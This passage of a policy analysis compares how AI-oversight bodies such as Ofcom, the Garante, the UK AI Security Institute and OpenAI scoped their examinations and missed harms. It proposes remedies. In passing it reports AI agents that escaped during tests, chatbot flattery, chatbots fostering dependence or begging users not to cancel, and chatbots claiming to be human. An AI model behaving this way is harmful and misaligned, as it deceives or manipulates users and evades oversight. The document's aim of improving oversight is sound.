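The table compares eight examiners. The waiting time runs from when the harm became public to when someone extended the examination to cover it. The last column applies the three-way test of whether examining the harm was the examiner's own job, another body's, or nobody's.

| Body | Named harm | Who set the scope | What it missed | Who found it | Time until the scope widened | Whose job it was |
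|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch data protection authority | Misuse of personal data | Legislators | A ruinous repayment rule | The National Ombudsman, then a parliamentary committee | About six years, for algorithms only | Another body's |
| Italy's Garante | Misuse of personal data | Legislators | Harmful chatbot replies to adults | The Garante itself | Not yet, after almost four years | Probably nobody's in 2023 |
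| New York City's consumer department | Hiring bias by race and sex | The City Council and the department | Age bias, and tools without audits | Researchers, federal and state officials | Not yet, after about three years | Age bias: another body's. Missing audits: its own |
| OpenAI | Catastrophic risks | The company | Flattery and emotional dependence | OpenAI and its users, after release | About a week for flattery, six months for dependence | Its own |
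| Anthropic | Catastrophic risks | The company | Little: it tested cyber ability without a threshold | Anthropic's testers | No wait | Its own |
| Ofcom | Illegal content online | Parliament | Grok's sexualised images | Users, journalists and campaigners | Rules planned for 2027 | Its own on X, partly nobody's elsewhere |
| UK AI Security Institute | Threats to security | Ministers | Bias in general-purpose models | The institute, in 2024 | Ministers narrowed it instead | Nobody's |
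| EU AI Office | Systemic risks | EU legislators | Agents that escaped during tests | The companies | Not yet | Disputed |

Outsiders often noticed the harm before the body with the mandate did, though usually after it had hurt people. Several bodies also examined less than they were allowed to. Ofcom could have asked X well before Christmas 2025 about a tool that edits strangers' photos, and OpenAI's own rules already discouraged flattery.

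A longer list of harms would have clearly helped in only three cases: the Garante, the AI Security Institute, and Ofcom's dealings with the standalone Grok service. Even with a longer list, the institute could have published results on bias but had no power to make any company act on them.

Two of those three bodies knew about the harm. The Garante named the danger to fragile users in February 2023, and the institute measured bias in career advice in 2024. A better way of finding harms would not have helped either, because they lacked the power or the instruction to continue. Anthropic is a different kind of exception because its staff tested cyber ability thoroughly and withheld a model, although the company's main policy didn't require it.

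We can't estimate from the table how often narrow mandates fail. Most of these cases became known because something went wrong in public, and much less would have been written about a regulator that quietly stopped a bad system.

### Where the examinations narrowed

When a law narrows coverage, the gap is easy to see, but few people can close it. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it searches the web and may not cover an equally harmful one that doesn't. Ofcom can't change that, and Parliament would need years to amend the Act.

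A metric is easier to change but harder to notice. New York's department chose to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, and it could change that cut-off by amending its rules. But an applicant who reads a reassuring impact ratio has no reason to suspect that the cut-off hid a disparity among the people the employer interviewed.

A severity cut-off excludes harms that are spread across many separate incidents. Under the Californian definition, each user whom a chatbot injures is a separate incident, so lowering the number of victims from 50 to 20 wouldn't cover these injuries. To cover them, legislators would have to let separate injuries from the same model count together and decide how to prove that the model caused them.

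Coverage also depends on the stage of development, which people tend to forget because it isn't on any list of harms. OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk tests on new frontier models, so it didn't run them on a routine update to an old model. The AI Act may not apply to an agent that escapes before its model is on sale. The obvious fix is to tie examinations to events, such as a change in a model's behavior or a break-in, instead of to a launch date.

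### Would broader mandates help?

Adding a missed harm to an oversight body's mandate is the simplest remedy, but *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) gives good reasons to doubt that it works by itself. Biber studied American federal agencies, nearly all of which have several goals. The National Park Service, for example, must protect Yosemite Valley from air pollution and also let millions of people drive there to see it.

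Biber starts from the multitask model and predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if pursuing it interferes with a goal that is easier to measure. For example, an agency can count the timber it sells more easily than it can count rare species, which are hard to find. The prediction holds even for hardworking officials who are independent of industry and want what the legislature wants, as long as the legislature can't be sure of their motives and has to reward them for results it can see.

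Biber argues that an agency often won't develop a better measure of the neglected goal, though in principle it could, because its history, its sense of mission and the professional training of its staff all favour the main goal. His main case study is the U.S. Forest Service, which some observers accuse of having put timber first for decades.

If Parliament told Ofcom to police emotional dependence as well as illegal images, dependence would fit the prediction closely. Ofcom can count takedowns and fines, but it has no accepted way to count dependent users, and any salary it spent on a psychologist would be unavailable for an investigator. It would probably publish a good discussion paper on dependence each year but bring very few cases.

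The prediction is weaker where work on one task also serves another. To find out whether a chatbot encourages suicide, which is illegal, a tester has to hold long conversations with it while posing as a lonely or desperate person. The same transcripts would show whether it tries to keep that person talking. A regulator that already tests for encouragement of suicide could do some of the testing for dependence with little extra effort, so dependence may be a better addition to Ofcom's work than, say, bias in hiring.

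Biber also lists options a legislature has besides adding a goal to an agency's mandate. It can take the decision back, split the agency, order the agency to develop better measures, or bring in a second agency. In the mildest version of this last option, which Biber calls "agency as lobbyist", the second agency can only comment on the first one's decisions. In the strongest, "agency as regulator", it can block them. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has something close to this power when another agency's project threatens an endangered species, and private citizens can sue to enforce it. Biber expects the stronger version to work better but cost far more, mostly in litigation.

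Britain already has half of the mild version of this remedy, since the AI Security Institute studies dependence and could comment on what Ofcom does about it. Ministers could complete it by requiring Ofcom to publish a reply to the institute's findings. This would take a few weeks of staff time a year and make neglect visible, but it wouldn't give Ofcom new powers.

### When a new specialist body is better

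A new body makes most sense when overseeing a harm requires skills that no existing regulator has, competes with the existing regulator's main work, and can be cleanly separated from that work. Tests for biological weapons meet all three conditions. They require secret knowledge and virologists, and they have little to do with the work of a communications regulator.

The ten-day example gives a rough idea of how much time is worth spending on separation. A generalist who split ten days evenly between two harms scored 4.47. Two specialist teams sharing the same ten days, each twice as effective as the generalist, would score higher even if setting up the second team took seven of those days. If the specialists were only 20% more effective, set-up could take no more than three days before they lost their advantage. The comparison also favours the generalist by assuming an even split, which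 on Biber's account a generalist wouldn't make.

But assigning each harm to a specialist body works only if the harms can be separated. Biber warns that splitting an agency is often not feasible because its goals are intertwined, and a chatbot's flattery, bad medical advice and encouragement of delusions may all come from one tendency to agree with people. Three bodies would then each order the company to retrain the same model. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, a study of agencies with conflicting missions, also finds that the classic remedies can backfire. Ranking the goals can lead staff to neglect the lower ones, and separating them can cause coordination failures.

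### Ways of finding a missed harm

A catch-all duty is easy to write, but a company can also satisfy it with almost no effort. OpenAI's promise to search for unknown unknowns lasted 16 months without leading to a release test for flattery, and the public documents that companies have written for the EU code show little sign of any risk beyond the four the code names.

Part of the weakness lies in who does the checking. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that the AI Act and California's SB 53 both rely mainly on self-assessment, in which the company chooses the method and defines the harmful behaviour. He contrasts this with European food law, where the law defines what is safe and national authorities take their own samples. The comparison works well for listed harms but less well for a catch-all duty, because lawmakers can't set a limit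 for a harm that nobody has thought of.

Regulators could still make the duty much stronger by collecting each company's list of the risks it considered and rejected. If four out of five companies had considered emotional dependence, the regulator would know to ask the fifth about it.

Incident reporting doesn't require anyone to foresee the harm. If the duty to report covers any serious injury, a company has to report even kinds of accident that the rule's drafters didn't imagine. The public registry of agent incidents is encouraging because many of the harmful cases it records involved no attacker, and so fell outside tests designed around attacks.

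Near misses are worth reporting too. At Texas City, escapes of material rose by half between 2002 and 2004, before the fatal explosion of March 2005. British financial regulators seem to be moving toward such reporting. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said in October 2026 that reports of major incidents should include significant AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

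The burden is mostly paperwork, including many reports that turn out to have nothing to do with AI. The larger problem is that someone has to notice an event and connect it to the AI system, and there is no such event when people slowly lose touch with their friends.

Companies could also reserve some testing time for open-ended search, in which testers use the system as different people might, without looking for a named harm. In the ten-day example, the tenth day on harm A added only 0.16, while the first day on a neglected harm added 1. A day of open search is therefore worthwhile if it has better than about a one in six chance of leading to a first useful day on a neglected harm. That threshold seems easy to meet for a product with hundreds of millions of users, although the one in six figure depends entirely on the example's square-root assumption.

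Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a fixed share of testing hours, so there is no direct evidence on how well one works. The closest evidence is from OpenAI's "vibe checks" of April 2025, in which testers raised doubts that the company overrode. Reserving more hours would not have fixed that, so a company would also need a rule that testers write down each concern and that someone with authority answers it before launch.

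Evaluators from outside the developer's setting can find problems that the developer's own staff wouldn't think to test for. Gaikwad needed a laptop and about two hours to find unsafe answers in five languages. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips, a law professor at Leicester, needed even less. In November 2026 Phillips asked several companion chatbots whether they were human and kept screenshots. One character on Character.ai answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to be "quite human". A chatbot on a rival service, Nastia, said it wasn't quite human. These answers don't prove that anyone was deceived, since most users presumably realise they aren't talking to Oscar Wilde, but a regulator could use them to decide what to test on a larger scale.

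Access is the main obstacle. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls that social media companies gave researchers access and later withdrew it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool in 2024. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside, because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Researchers have to ask users to donate their chats, and those who volunteer may not be the ones in trouble.

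The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the data held by the largest platforms. A similar right to chatbot data would probably widen coverage more than adding evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill. It would need strict privacy rules, since people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else.

### Ways of giving a harm an examiner

If the Garante or the AI Security Institute finds a harm, the finding is of no use unless someone has the job of dealing with it. One easy way to expose such gaps is for every examiner to publish a statement of what it did not test. An examiner might write: "We did not test whether adults become dependent on this model over several months, and we know of no one who has." Other examiners would then know where to look, and a minister who read only the summary would not assume that a model that passed tests for cyberattacks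 had passed tests for every harm.

A few statements of this kind exist. Anthropic's 2024 policy explained in a footnote why it left out persuasion. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* lists the features that put a chatbot beyond the regulator's powers and adds that any change is a matter for government and Parliament. Ministers have since proposed to close much of that gap. They had already promised to look at chatbots, so Ofcom's statement can't explain much of the proposal, but it did make the gap hard to deny.

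Financial regulation shows why it is risky for oversight bodies to stay silent about what they don't cover, because many people assume that somebody is checking. EconoTimes reports an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who had invested or were thinking about it, in which 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that regulation covered financial information from AI. In a larger survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% recognised that they would have no formal recourse if they followed a general chatbot's investment advice.

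The FCA has asked chatbot companies for clear disclaimers but set no deadline. Companies may resist, because admitting they didn't test for a harm could help someone who later sues over it. Their lawyers may also produce a list so long that nobody reads it. A short form would work better, listing each omitted harm, the reason for omitting it and who does examine it, with a blank where nobody does.

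Regulators can also compare their powers directly. In Britain, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together Ofcom, the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report to the FCA's board on AI in retail finance, calls the coordination among such regulators excellent. This is an insider's view, since Mills was still at the FCA, though about to leave. Mills still wants the regulators to work together more on consumer protection, especially where AI agents shop on people's behalf, and to bring in others when a problem falls outside the core members' remits.

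A forum costs little and is a good answer to Tirole's worry that each agency assumes another is in charge. But sharing information about Grok gave neither Ofcom nor the Information Commissioner's Office any new power. If none of the four members has a mandate for a harm, the forum can do little more than record that. Mills recommends that the FCA and its partners work out the role of each forum and committee so that there are no gaps in coverage. This is useful mainly if someone outside those bodies then acts on the gaps they find.

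Reviews of a regulator's boundary can go further, because they examine whether the boundary is still in the right place. The FCA regulates activities, so its rules can apply to a bank, a technology firm or, as Mills remarks, a dentist. If a woman asks both her bank's advice app and ChatGPT which pension fund to choose, she may get the same answer. But the FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, while a tool built to give financial advice would probably fall within it.

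Mills drew on 140 written submissions and consumer research, and found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. In the report, published on 6 July 2026, Mills recommended that the FCA review this boundary within three to six months. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave it alone. Mills also pointed out a faster route than a new Act. Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can bring a specific activity under regulation on the FCA's recommendation.

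The FCA has responded cautiously. By October it was working on six of Mills's seven recommendations, but Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, ruled out pressing for new legislation. *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords had already challenged the regulator by early September over whether to bring ChatGPT within its remit.

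The FCA may be right. Mills accepted that guidance could provide much of the clarity people need, and disclaimers might be enough while chatbots only talk and don't move money. Still, a regulator reviewing its own boundary has a stake in the result, because a wider remit brings more work and blame and may not bring more money. A reviewer who reported to the Treasury or Parliament would have less reason to hesitate. AI also changes so quickly that a review every five years would nearly always be out of date. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between starting work in late 2025 and publishing.

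### A companion chatbot in Britain

A hypothetical 70-year-old widower pays for a companion chatbot, talks to it for five hours a night and has stopped seeing his friends. The chatbot never says anything illegal. In late 2026, at least six organisations could examine some part of this service.

| Who | What it could examine | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Age checks if the chatbot can produce pornography, and illegal content if it searches the web or lets users share | Lawful conversations with an adult |
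| Information Commissioner's Office | How the company uses what he tells it | Whether the conversations harm him, unless courts accept a bold reading of the law |
| CMA | Misleading or aggressive selling, such as a character that begs him not to cancel | Dependence that involves no sales tactic |
| Medicines regulator | A chatbot that its maker presents as a treatment | A chatbot sold as company |
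| AI Security Institute | Dependence itself, as research | No power to order a change |
| The chatbot's maker | Everything, including months of his conversations | No clear duty to look or to publish |

No organisation in the table is both responsible for examining the widower's dependence and able to act on it. Ofcom comes closest in practice, because it already deals with these companies. It is investigating Novi, whose companion service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). But the investigation concerns age checks for pornography, which the widower would pass.

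Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, on 24 November. According to Ofcom figures from the same day, reported in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to. Britain has roughly eight million people of that age, so if three quarters of them use chatbots, that is about half a million children. Wanting someone to talk to isn't dependence, and the chatbot may help some of them.

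The first remedy to try is incident reporting. Suppose every companion service had to tell Ofcom within 15 days of learning that its chatbot had contributed to serious harm to a user's mental health. The EU code sets the same deadline for the largest models. If a service had 200,000 British users and one in 1,000 came to serious harm in a year, there would be 200 cases. The company might hear of only 20, but that would be enough for a few staff to read closely and look for a pattern. Ofcom has no such source now.

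Reports alone would give Ofcom information it could not act on, so the second remedy is a boundary review that must end by naming a responsible body. The government's consultation on chatbots, which is open until 26 January 2027, would be a natural place to start. DCMS notes that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for regulators to find. But ministers took their new power in order to deal with illegal content, so a duty covering lawful dependence would probably need further legislation. The government has at least recognised the issue for children. Diciu reported for the radio station LBC that a separate consultation on children's online safety would look at "emotionally dependent relationships" with chatbots.

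The body given this job would need something to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* argues that rules aimed at sexual features miss the designs that cause compulsive use, and that general assistants such as ChatGPT have those designs too. It points to British government guidance on AI products for schools, which already warns against systems that imply they have emotions, cultivate personal relationships with users or prolong use. Testers could check for the last of these, for example, by saying goodnight to a companion chatbot 100 times and counting how often it tries to keep them talking.

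Each remedy makes up for some of the other's faults. On Biber's account, Ofcom would tend to neglect dependence in favour of illegal content, which it can count. Incident reports and the goodnight test would give Ofcom numbers for dependence too, and Parliament could ask about any rise. Companies would have more reason to report carefully if a regulator read their reports and could fine them for omitting cases.

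The widower might still go unnoticed. He hasn't been to hospital, his family may not know about the chatbot, and he would tell anyone who asked that he enjoys it. Finding people like him would take a study that followed users for months and compared them with similar people who had no companion chatbot. The AI Security Institute has the staff to run such a study, and chatbot makers have most of the data.
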